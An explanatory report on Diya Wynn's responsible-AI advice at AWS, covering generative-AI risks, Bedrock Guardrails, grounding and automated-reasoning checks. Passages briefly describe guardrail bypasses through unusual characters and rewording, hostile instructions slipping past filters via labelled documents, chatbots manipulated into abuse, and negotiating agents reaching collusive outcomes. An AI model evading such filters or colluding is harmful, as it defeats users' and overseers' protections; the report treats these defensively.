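# Diya Wynn on the responsible use of generative AI in companies

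## Wynn's role at AWS and what she means by responsible AI

Diya Wynn is a technologist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the arm of Amazon that rents computing power, software and AI models to other organisations. She started the practice that advises AWS customers on responsible AI, and she now works on public policy at AWS. Her advice to companies appears in interviews, conference talks and AWS publications. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of it has concerned generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request.

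Generative AI runs on foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model on a very large, broad set of data, and many companies then use the same model for different tasks, such as summarising contracts or answering customers' questions. Wynn's AWS colleague Rebecca Gonzales explained generative AI and foundation models in much the same way in *A Public Sector Perspective on Responsible AI* (2023), a slide deck for a Texas government technology event.

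Few companies train their own foundation model. Those that do can choose the training data and change it when a test reveals a problem. A company that rents a vendor's finished model has usually seen little of what went into it, but still controls which model it picks, what it uses the model for, which documents and instructions it supplies, and what checks it applies to the answers. A company can also train a vendor's model a little further on its own data, but most of the vendor's choices stay in place.

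Renting a model also changes what customers can expect from an upgrade. In *Responsible AI in Practice*, the AWS technologist Nashlie Sephus (2021) compared machine learning with traditional software. Engineers specify traditional software in human language, customers do not expect to test it, and a new release works at least as well as the old one on every input. With machine learning, datasets replace the written specification, customers should test, and a new release works at least as well overall, but not necessarily on every input. So a vendor can improve a model on average but make it worse at the task a customer rents it for. In *Responsible AI is everybody's job*, a late 2025 interview with MENA Tech, Wynn made the more modest point that the procurement staff who buy models need to know which questions to ask.

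### From cloud projects to public policy

Wynn joined AWS in 2017 and helped customers move their computing to AWS and reorganise their staff around it. The idea for the practice came around 2019. According to AWS's *Responsible AI for the greater good* (2024), she read about data, AI and virtual reality while thinking about how to prepare her two school-age sons for work, and noticed how few diverse voices were shaping these fields. Amazon lets staff of any rank submit written proposals to management, and Wynn proposed a team that would work directly with customers. According to an Essence article that AWS paid for, she pitched it to the leaders of AWS's Professional Services group in 2020. They approved and funded it.

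Customers had already begun to ask AWS about responsible AI. The best account of their questions is *AWS and the Journey to Responsible AI with Diya Wynn* (Quinn, 2023), a podcast that Corey Quinn recorded at AWS's re:Invent conference in late 2022, the same week OpenAI released ChatGPT. Customers asked what other customers were doing, what to watch out for, and whether tools existed to reduce bias. Privacy and security often came up first. AWS surveyed its customer-facing staff to collect these questions so that it could respond with what Wynn called "a product or service". She added that part of the job was to see needs before customers did.

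In the talk *Accelerating AI Adoption* (DataEthics4All, 2021), Wynn cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 85% of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. The forecast is weak evidence of how many projects actually failed. She also cited Deloitte's finding that companies knew about bias and opacity but lacked the skills to deal with them, which is closer to the gap her team set out to fill. Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023) describes two of her cases. An insurer knew that its data were biased and wanted its staff trained to build with that in mind. A cosmetics company wanted to use computer vision to recommend products to shoppers who were staying at home during the pandemic, and had to make sure the system would work for everyone it hoped to serve.

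Wynn moved into policy gradually. A 2023 biography from the law firm Ropes & Gray gives her title as Senior Practice Manager but says she was already meeting legislators and policymakers around the world. In the June 2024 podcast episode *Diya Wynn*, Werbach (2024) introduced her as the leader of a team that helps customers. In December 2025, Tech Talks Daily's *How AWS Is Building Trust Into Responsible AI Adoption* (2025) gave her title as Principal for Responsible AI and Global AI Public Policy, so her title probably changed between those dates. She told MENA Tech that other AWS teams evaluate and test the company's products, while hers looks at how responsible AI meets laws and regulations. Her recent advice draws on her experience counselling many customers and her current work with lawmakers, not on testing AWS's models.

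### The record and its limits

Nearly everything on record from Wynn is talk, mostly in trade-press interviews, at conferences and on AWS's own pages. She said all of it as an employee of a company that sells AI models, tools for checking them and, on pages such as AWS's *Contact our Responsible ML Experts*, paid help with using them responsibly. The podcast with Quinn and the 2021 talk have long transcripts, so her wording there is fairly reliable. Tech Brew edited its interview for length and clarity. The newsletter The AI Economy (2024) attributes a four-part strategy to her that is largely the interviewer's summary of Amazon's corporate position. The World Economic Forum lists an article of hers on diverse voices in AI, but AWS's blogs seem to carry no post under her byline; the posts on responsible AI there come from colleagues such as Peter Hallinan, in *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms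 its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI*. There is little evidence of results. AWS's 2024 profile of her mentions hundreds of conversations with customers, partners and researchers but gives no figure for what changed at any company afterwards. Her employer's interest does not refute her advice, but it makes some claims easy for her to make, especially that responsibility and rapid adoption go together.

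### Her definition

Wynn told MENA Tech that responsible AI covers how a company designs, builds, releases and uses its AI systems, with the aim to "minimize risk and maximize benefit". She had given Sweeney (2025) a similar definition a few months earlier, in *Fundamentals of a Responsible AI Framework*, adding that the work should proceed "safely, securely and inclusively". The definition predates both interviews and is as much AWS's as hers. Gonzales used nearly the same words in 2023, but began with an organisation's structure, principles and practices that support building and running AI.

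In Wynn's definition, "responsible" describes what people do throughout the life of a system. Other definitions describe the system itself. Sephus took hers from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which defines it as AI that is innovative and trustworthy and respects human rights and democratic values. The difference matters to a company that rents its model, because the company cannot make the vendor's model trustworthy but can answer for how it chooses and uses it. Wynn's definition also makes many people besides engineers responsible, so she insists that a company programme must cover culture, people and processes as well as technology.

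The definition gives no way to decide between risks and benefits when they conflict, or to determine whose risks count. Sephus warns in her slides that a company can rarely maximise everything at once, since protecting privacy can make data coarser and a model's behaviour harder to explain, and publishing more about a model can help an attacker. Wynn has wavered on this herself. When Quinn suggested that big companies must have found machine learning worth the risk, Wynn replied that it was not worth it, but later in the same answer she said that using AI was well worth the risk if companies did it responsibly. She was probably talking about two different risks, that of using AI at all and that of using it carelessly, but this distinction gives a manager little help with a borderline project.

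Wynn accepts that some uses of AI should not go ahead. When MENA Tech asked where she draws the line, she pointed to a moratorium on certain uses of AI in law enforcement, including some applications of computer vision, where the potential for misuse outweighed the benefit. She did not give a threshold that another company could apply to its own uses of AI.

Wynn argues for responsible AI mainly on the grounds of trust. In the 2021 talk, she said that people do not trust what they do not understand, and that a company that loses trust damages its products, then the technology's reputation, and eventually everyone's ability to use it for things that matter. She repeated the point to Tech Brew two years later, saying that one firm's failure makes customers warier of other providers too. The argument is plausible, and it also suits a cloud company's interests because it favors more use of AI.

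### Seven pillars and eight dimensions

Before the generative boom, the practice used a framework called AWS Ratio. The World Economic Forum biography *Diya Wynn* credits her leadership of the team with its creation. In the 2021 talk, she described it as a series of stages, from first discovering a use for AI to having a system in production. At each stage, her team questioned the customer, looked for gaps and risks, and then helped introduce better practices. Seven "pillars" defined the areas to examine. They were also meant to clarify who was responsible for what and give the customer something to monitor over time.

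She did not name the pillars, and AWS does not appear to have published their names. The likeliest description is in Gonzales, where a slide headed "Responsible AI framework" has seven statements without labels. In paraphrase, they call for:

- systems that fit the company's mission, social norms and the law
- design that minimises bias and represents people inclusively
- data use and decisions that a person can understand
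- protection of data, model and infrastructure against unauthorised use
- education about a system's purpose, use and impact
- human involvement in, and responsibility for, design, decisions and outcomes
- a mix of skills, experiences, perspectives and cultural backgrounds

The slide credits neither Wynn nor Ratio, but its items are very probably Wynn's seven pillars. This is an inference from the matching number and from the rest of the deck, which closely follows her 2021 talk. Both call responsible AI a multidisciplinary problem that draws on philosophy, law and social science, and both promise a new operating model made up of people, process and technology.

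AWS was also using a second list at the time. Sephus's slides, marked copyright 2022, list six "dimensions" by which AWS judges a system: explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and security, governance, and transparency. AWS's responsible AI page still listed those six in a copy from May 2024. The current page, AWS's *Responsible AI*, lists eight. The table compares these eight with both older lists; the pairings in the last column are approximate.

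| Dimension today | What AWS means by it | Among the earlier six? | Nearest of the seven parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Considering effects on different groups | Yes | Minimising bias |
| Explainability | Understanding and evaluating outputs | Yes | Understandable data use and decisions |
| Privacy and security | Obtaining, using and protecting data and models properly | Yes | Protection against unauthorised use |
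| Safety | Preventing harmful output and misuse | No | None |
| Controllability | Being able to monitor and steer the system | No | Human involvement, in part |
| Veracity and robustness | Correct outputs, even from unexpected or hostile inputs | Robustness only | None |
| Governance | Good practice along the supply chain, by providers and deployers | Yes | Fit with mission, norms and law, in part |
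| Transparency | Letting people make informed choices about a system | Yes | Education, in part |

The seven parts have more to do with people than AWS's eight dimensions do. One part covers education, and another covers the make-up of the team, which has no counterpart among the eight. AWS calls its dimensions technical properties inherent in every AI system, a description that fits most of them but is a stretch for governance. A company could do well on one list and badly on the other, since a diverse and well-trained team can still release a chatbot that invents facts.

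The older lists leave out areas where generative AI causes trouble. AWS's *Responsible AI for mission-based organizations* observes that safety and controllability apply to all machine learning but show up mostly in generative systems, and AWS documentation gives veracity, or truthfulness, more weight for generative AI than for older kinds. The change in governance matters particularly to companies that rent models, because the term now covers both the firm that supplies a model and the firm that deploys it. In the May 2024 version it meant processes within an organisation. Gonzales's deck reflects the subject partway through this change. It has a separate slide on generative AI's challenges, including misinformation and toxic output, but the seven-part framework mentions neither.

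Wynn started from the same point in her 2022 interview with Quinn, which did not cover generative AI. She gave the examples of a person whom police wrongly arrest after a system misidentifies them, and a company that values homes unfairly when the owners are people of colour. In both, a system makes a judgement about somebody, and she proposed remedies suited to that problem: better data, more varied teams, awareness of one's own bias, and asking early on whether AI is the right tool.

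Ten months later Wynn told Tech Brew that the message to customers had not changed, although copyright and intellectual property had become concerns too. Her holistic, people-centred approach has stayed the same throughout, but the properties she tells companies to test for have changed. When MENA Tech asked her in late 2025 where a company should start, she said it should choose its own dimensions and decide how to measure them, and she gave examples from AWS: fairness, robustness, security, privacy and veracity.

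## The risks she names and how they arise

The risks of generative AI that Wynn raises with companies are hallucination, toxicity, bias, privacy and intellectual property. Her list is close to that of her employer, Amazon, which said in July 2023 that it assessed its products for accuracy, fairness, intellectual property, appropriate use, toxicity and privacy. She leaves out only appropriate use, which covers requests for things like medical diagnoses or help with crimes.

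Most of these risks arise from how developers train foundation models. A language model receives huge amounts of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, but it still answers a question by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

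### Hallucination

In SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024), Wynn said that hallucinations worried customers who wanted to use large language models, and that some public systems had given people false information. She was helping to announce an AWS tool for detecting hallucinations. Her colleague Anubhav Mishra, a product manager, explained that hallucinations kept happening because models predict the next token and some predictions are wrong.

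That process does not check whether a sentence is true. If a fact appears thousands of times in the training data, the most likely continuation is usually correct. If the data contain nothing about a small airline's refund rules, the model can still produce one that sounds real. Mishra added that supplying a company's own documents does not fully solve this, because a model can run two passages together or mix in material from its training. It can also give an answer that matches the documents but does not address the question. AWS counts that as a hallucination too, so its definition is broader than the usual one.

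The way models are tested has made the problem worse. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give a point for a right answer but don't penalize a wrong one. Guessing therefore earns more points on average than answering "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

Their own test, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, was designed to expose guessing. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model gets no documents and no web search, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right:

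hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In late 2026 the rates for leading models differed enormously. The table combines two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
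| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or fewer than 5 in every 100 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions.

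Models have improved a great deal on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, the lowest rate was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The launch rates are only roughly comparable with today's, because the firm has since removed questions that were public or had become too easy, as it explained when announcing version 5 of its Intelligence Index. But GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed between the two versions, so the revision probably accounts for little of the improvement.

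As Sephus points out, a new release can do worse on some inputs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index, but its hallucination rate rose by nine points. Gemini 4 Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but also guessed more often.

The test is less informative about a chatbot that answers from a company's documents. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes as 3,000 private questions, still allows no tools, so it does not measure the mix-ups that Mishra described. A low rate should still help such a chatbot, since a model that can detect when it lacks an answer is better placed to search for one.

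The best-known example of a wrong answer costing a company money is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which is not one of Wynn's examples. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

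The case is better evidence about liability than about foundation models. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in the month of ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may well have been an older kind of system. The damages were tiny, but they would not be if thousands of customers received the same wrong answer. Some companies have kept language models away from tasks where an error is unacceptable. Intuit, which makes tax software, told TechTarget in late 2023 that it did not trust any language model to calculate taxes (*AWS customers grapple with generative AI shortfalls*). It instead used a system that always gives the same answer to the same question.

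### Toxicity

DQIndia's *Integrating Responsible AI in Enterprises* reports that Wynn listed toxic content and intellectual property disputes among the heightened risks of generative AI at re:Inforce, AWS's security conference, in June 2024, and warned that both could damage a company's reputation and finances. The reporter is paraphrasing her, perhaps loosely, since the article also calls Amazon's approach "constitutional AI", which is Anthropic's name for one of its training methods.

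Models learn abusive language because the internet contains a lot of it. Developers filter the training data and train models to refuse, but filtering out every insult would also remove novels, court records and the material that a moderation tool needs to recognise insults. Users can therefore sometimes still get a model to produce abusive text with a carefully worded request. In January 2024 a customer got the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot, but screenshots had already spread widely.

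The instructions a company gives a model can cause the same trouble even without a hostile user. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Its developer, xAI, said outdated instructions had made it echo the tone of extremist posts. Companies that rent models write such instructions themselves, and bad ones can undo some of the vendor's work.

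Mainstream models now seldom produce hate speech in response to ordinary questions. The harder problem for most companies is deciding what counts as toxic. A vendor's default filter reflects the vendor's own definition, but a hospital needs frank language about sex and drugs that a toy shop would block, and a translation service may have to render an insult accurately. AWS's *Responsible AI in the generative era* lists defining, measuring and reducing toxicity among the new difficulties of generative AI.

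### Bias

Wynn sees bias partly as unequal performance. She told Tech Brew in September 2023 that an algorithm or service should work equally well for different subgroups, such as those defined by ethnicity, sexual orientation or ability. She added that the right test depends on the use. A few months later, AWS reported her view that systems may fail to serve some subgroups unless their builders explicitly design for those groups.

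She also says that bias goes beyond race and gender. Her example is a model trained on commercial data and used in a religious or public-sector setting. Such a model could treat a parishioner or someone claiming benefits as a customer to sell to, even if it treated every ethnic group identically. This point is more useful to a company that rents a model, because the vendor chose the data for a general market and the company knows its own setting better.

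Both kinds of bias come from the text a model is trained on. In learning to predict that text, the model learns which words tend to go together, including stereotypes about who does which job. It learns most about the people, languages and situations that appear most often. Later training can suppress crude stereotypes but may leave subtler differences, such as a warmer tone in one reference letter than in another.

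Wynn's equal-performance test suits a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, because a company can count the errors for each group. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because many replies to the same question can be acceptable. A tester therefore has to compare replies to requests that differ only in, say, the person's name, and judge whether the differences matter. Buyers can't rely on a general bias score, because the result depends so much on the task.

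Wynn told MENA Tech in late 2025 that the harm to a company is partly missed opportunity. A product can look successful in one context while putting other people at a disadvantage, and the company may never learn about the customers it failed to serve. The legal risk is easier to see, particularly in hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in May 2025 provisionally allowed job applicants over 40 to jointly bring an age discrimination claim over software that screens applications. The case is not specifically about foundation models, but companies now use those to sort applications too. At AWS's 2023 conference, the television provider Dish told TechTarget that it worried about bias in hiring and wanted to understand the data behind the models it used, but a company that rents its model can usually test only the output.

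### Privacy

Wynn usually speaks of privacy as a single concern. A November 2023 Tech Brew article about a survey of business leaders paraphrased her as saying that privacy, bias and explainability should be central to any AI strategy. But private information leaks in at least three ways, and a remedy for one does little to prevent the others.

The simplest leak happens when an employee pastes confidential material into an outside tool. The text goes to the vendor's computers, and the contract determines how long the vendor keeps the text and whether it may be used for training. Samsung banned staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after employees released sensitive information this way, and TechTarget also reported bans at Verizon and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. Vendors now commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, but that promise doesn't cover an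 employee who uses a personal account.

A model can also reproduce private information from its training data. Training can make it memorize a passage so well that it completes the passage when given the right opening words, even though it has no list of documents to look up. This is more likely for text that appears many times in the data. A company that rents a finished model cannot remove memorized passages, and a company that trains the model further on its customer records creates the same risk for those customers.

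The third leak involves retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a company's documents and passes the relevant ones to the model to use in its answer. If the search does not check what the employee is allowed to see, a question about pay may produce an answer drawn from a confidential salary file. The model is working as intended, and the fault lies in the permissions. A more capable model makes the problem worse by finding and summarising files that nobody would have come across by hand.

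In a 2023 slide, her colleague Gonzales urged public bodies to bring the model to their data instead of sending data to the model, which is also the kind of service AWS sells. This is good advice against the first leak but does nothing about the other two.

The search index itself can be sensitive. Many retrieval systems store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar lists. In the AWS talk *re:Invent 2025* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Kearns and Hallinan noted that researchers can partly reconstruct the original data from embeddings. A company should therefore protect the index as carefully as the documents. Kearns also warned that the separation people make between, for example, their medical and financial records may be lost when the records are converted to embeddings.

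### Intellectual property

Wynn has treated copyright as a responsible AI issue since at least September 2023. Some copyright owners object that a developer copied their work to train a model, and others object that the model's output copies it. Claims about training are mostly a risk for the developer, but a company that publishes the model's text or images can also face claims about output. Some vendors promise to cover the cost of those claims.

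US courts gave their first substantial rulings on training in 2025, and these did not agree:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge ruled in February that Ross had infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The tool did not use generative AI. Ross appealed.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in June that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to US copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.
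- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta two days later, because the authors had offered too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. The judge added that in many circumstances such training would be illegal.

The *Bartz* settlement depended on how Anthropic got the books, so it does not establish that developers must pay to train on books. But it does give companies a practical reason to ask vendors how they got their training data.

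The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles almost word for word. A judge let the main claims proceed in 2025, and the case was still undecided at the end of that year. European courts disagreed about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts could reproduce them, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. Appeals and newer judgments can change any of these positions, so a company can't safely rely on them without current legal advice.

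Generated code carries a similar risk because it may match open-source code whose licence sets conditions. Amazon said in 2023 that its coding assistant displayed the licence and a link to the original in such cases. A company may also be unable to stop others from copying what its model produces, because a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author.

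### What the list leaves out

All five risks concern what a model produces or reveals while a company uses it for ordinary work. Wynn does not list effects on the work itself, so a company could manage all five risks well and still replace half its staff. Gonzales's 2023 list of challenges also included plagiarism and cheating, and disruption to the nature of work.

Wynn also gives little attention to deliberate misuse. When MENA Tech asked her about the biggest risks, especially deepfakes, she did not mention deepfakes. She said that one of the biggest risks was the belief that a company must choose between responsibility and innovation, which leads people to ignore responsibility and "just run fast". That risk concerns how managers think, and her answer does not help a finance department that receives a convincing fake video call from its chief executive.

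The most serious gap in late 2026 concerns AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. An agent that invents a refund rule may also pay the refund. Wynn seems to have said nothing substantial in public about agents, although Kearns and Hallinan devoted their talk to them at the conference where she spoke to MENA Tech. Kearns cited research in which language models negotiating prices reached outcomes that a regulator would consider collusion. Each agent's behaviour might look reasonable on its own, so checking answers one at a time for Wynn's five risks would not reveal the problem. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, reported on 1 December that governance and security were a key focus of AWS's new strategy for agents.

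Wynn also appears to have said nothing in public about catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of very capable AI. In November 2023 a Tech Brew reporter wrote that the average business worries far less about human-level AI than about privacy, bias and explainability. That remark is easy to mistake for Wynn's because a paraphrase of her follows it. Her employer has since joined the debate about catastrophic risk. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray* (2026) reported in September that Amazon was calling for rigorous testing and safeguards. Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026) reports that in November AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said AI safety could not rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold. Wynn may be silent only because her job is to advise companies on everyday uses, and her silence is not evidence that she thinks the larger risks are small.

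## Guardrails, testing and human oversight

Wynn recommends addressing these risks with both technical checks and trained people. In 2024 she told AWS that companies need a strategic framework, "necessary guardrails" and education for all their staff. She has promoted Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, since renamed Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Bedrock is an AWS service that lets companies rent foundation models, and Guardrails checks the text that goes into and comes out of a model. AWS says Guardrails also works with models from outside Bedrock, including OpenAI's and Google's.

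### One question through a guarded system

*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a page of AWS technical documentation, describes a fictional bank that charges 1% for international transfers, nothing for domestic ones and $10 a month for a checking account. Suppose a customer types her account number into this bank's chatbot and asks what it costs to send money abroad.

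Her question first goes through a prompt filter. The bank can set the filter to block abusive language, particular words or whole topics, such as investment advice. It can also check for prompt attacks, which are attempts to make the model ignore its rules. When the filter detects personal data, it can block the question or replace the account number with a tag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). These checks reduce toxic exchanges and keep some private data away from the model, but they don't prevent false answers to questions that pass the filter.

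A developer can also switch these filters off by accident. To use AWS's check for hallucinations, the developer labels the customer's question and the bank's documents so that the software can tell them apart. The other filters, including those for abuse, personal data and prompt attacks, then skip the labelled text unless the developer adds a second label, so a hostile instruction hidden in a document could get through.

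Next, a search finds the fee list and passes it to the model with the question. This retrieval step makes hallucination less likely, because the model no longer depends on what it learned in training. But if the search returns last year's fee list, the model will give last year's fee. The search can also expose a confidential file if the bank has set file permissions incorrectly.

The model then writes an answer. Its vendor has trained it to refuse many harmful requests, which gives some protection even without a filter. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and Guardrails does not check that reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A bank that shows the reasoning to customers therefore shows them unfiltered text.

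An answer filter checks again for abuse and private data, and compares the answer with the fee list. Because it checks one answer at a time, it can't show whether the chatbot gives some groups of customers worse help than others. The filters AWS lists also don't check for copied text.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Incorporate offline and online human* (2024), a repost from an AWS blog, describes a chatbot that hands a conversation to human experts when an issue arises. The system logs the whole exchange so it can be added to the knowledge base. The experts can correct the cases they receive, but a fluent false answer that passes every filter may never reach them. If an expert makes a mistake, the chatbot may later repeat it from the knowledge base.

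### How the grounding check works

AWS launched its hallucination check, the Contextual Grounding Check, in July 2024. Wynn told SiliconANGLE that she was excited about it because it let customers "feel much more comfortable deploying generative AI services".

The check takes a source, a question and an answer, and scores the answer on grounding (whether the source supports it) and relevance (whether it addresses the question). In AWS's simplest example, the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" is true but gets a low relevance score.

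The company sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for both the grounding score and the relevance score, and the check blocks any answer that falls below either threshold. With both thresholds at 0.7, it blocks an answer that scores 0.9 for grounding and 0.6 for relevance. AWS Community's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* suggests a high threshold for a customer-facing financial service, but warns that a higher threshold blocks more answers.

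In AWS's bank example, the fee list gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late. When a customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, the chatbot answers 23.99%. AWS classes this answer as ungrounded because the source gives that number for a different charge. A customer would probably miss the error, and so might a busy employee who searched the fee list for the number.

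AWS offers two versions of the check. Classic marks an answer down even for a reasonable inference and does not support conversational uses, while Standard allows for reasoning and conversation. A company that does not choose a version gets Classic. The same answer can score differently in the two versions, so AWS tells companies to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. If the chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the customer may read an irrelevant answer before the check has finished.

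The check can only compare an answer with the source it receives, so it would pass a false statement copied from an outdated policy. When the developer supplies several documents, the check combines them, so it does not determine which of two conflicting policies is in force.

### What a 75% filter leaves behind

AWS says the check can filter out more than 75% of hallucinated responses when a model answers from documents or summarises them. SiliconANGLE's report of the claim includes no figure for how many sound answers the check blocks, which a company also needs to know.

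Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and the check catches 75 of those. If it blocks no sound answers, customers receive 925 answers, of which 25 are hallucinated. The table also shows what happens if the check blocks 5% of the sound answers, both for this chatbot and for a better one that hallucinates 20 times in 1,000. The 5% is an assumption, not an AWS figure.

| | 100 hallucinated, no sound answers blocked | 100 hallucinated, 5% of sound answers blocked | 20 hallucinated, 5% of sound answers blocked |
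|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers blocked | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Sound answers blocked | 0 | 45 | 49 |
| Answers delivered | 925 | 880 | 936 |
| Hallucinated answers delivered | 25 (2.7%) | 25 (2.8%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Sound share of all blocked answers | 0% | 38% | 77% |

The filter is worth having in the first two cases, since it cuts the share of false answers from 10% to under 3%. But in the last case, more than three-quarters of the answers it blocks are fine. A company that upgrades its model should retest the filter, because the same settings may now annoy customers more than they protect them.

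A single score can also hide a small error in a long answer. Amazon Science's *New tool, dataset help detect hallucinations in large language models* describes RefChecker, a tool that breaks an answer into separate claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It marks each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the source. If an answer contains nine correct claims and one wrong date, RefChecker marks the date separately. Amazon's researchers found that a majority vote among several automatic checkers agreed best with human judges, though the method still depends on checkers that make mistakes.

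Independent tests of AWS's filters are scarce. For a client's legal chatbot, the consultancy Caylent compared the grounding check with a scoring method built on Anthropic's Claude. It stressed the need for correct answers to measure against. Any company can create these by having its own experts label a few hundred answers before it sets a threshold.

There is more evidence on filters for harmful content. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025), Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, compared three unnamed cloud platforms. Their prompt filters caught between about half and just over 90% of attempts to break the rules. The strictest also blocked about 13% of harmless prompts, while the other two blocked under 1%. One of those two caught nearly as many attacks as the strictest, so good protection doesn't always mean many false alarms. Determined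 attackers can get through more often by disguising their prompts. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett and colleagues (2025) used unusual characters and small changes of wording, and certain methods succeeded on every attempt against some filters.

### The 85% claim

AWS's best-known figure for harmful content is harder to interpret because reports describe it differently. TechRepublic's *AWS Summit* paraphrases Wynn as saying that custom Guardrails can reduce up to 85% of harmful content. SiliconANGLE adds that the comparison is with the protection already built into the models on Bedrock. BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024) reports that Guardrails blocks 85% more harmful content than that built-in protection.

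These wordings mean different things. Take 1,000 harmful requests and a model that refuses 400 of them without help:

- If Guardrails and the model together stop 85% of all the requests, 150 get through.
- If they stop 85% more than the model does alone, they stop 740, and 260 get through.
- If Guardrails stops 85% of what the model misses, 90 get through.

BigDATAwire's wording best fits the comparison with built-in protection, but the 85% figure can't hold for a model that already refuses more than 54% of harmful requests, because 85% more than that would exceed 100%. "Up to" also makes the figure a best case. The figure is evidence that a filter helped at least one model on AWS's test, but it is little evidence of how much a filter would help a current model that already refuses most such requests.

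The newer figure has the same problem. AWS's responsible AI page says Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful content, while AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* says it detects harmful multimodal content, such as text with images, with up to 88% accuracy. Accuracy normally counts correct decisions about harmless content too. If 950 of 1,000 images are harmless, a filter that blocks nothing is 95% accurate. A buyer should ask how many harmful items the filter missed and how many harmless items it blocked.

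### Checking answers against rules

AWS later added a different kind of safeguard, Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* presents them as a way to validate answers mathematically. A company turns a written policy into formal rules. The system then translates the chatbot's answer into the same terms and uses logic to test whether the answer is consistent with the rules.

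Air Canada's bereavement policy would suit this method. One rule could bar passengers from claiming the discount after they have travelled. An answer promising a refund after travel would contradict that rule, and the check could identify the rule. A grounding score would only show that the answer was probably unsupported.

AWS claims 99% accuracy for these checks and describes the resulting answers as "provably truthful". But the translation from ordinary language is inexact, so the system can misread an answer or a policy and reach a wrong result even if its logic is exact. The proof also shows only that the answer agrees with the company's rules. The checks are most useful for matters such as refunds, eligibility and spending limits, and of little use for something like a condolence letter.

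### Testing for fairness

Wynn's fairness test is meant to show whether a system serves everyone equally well, which guardrails can't do. She told Tech Brew that AWS uses a tool called SageMaker Clarify to look for bias in data and in working systems, and offers it to customers. A company picks an attribute, such as age, and Clarify compares groups during data preparation, after training and once the system is in use.

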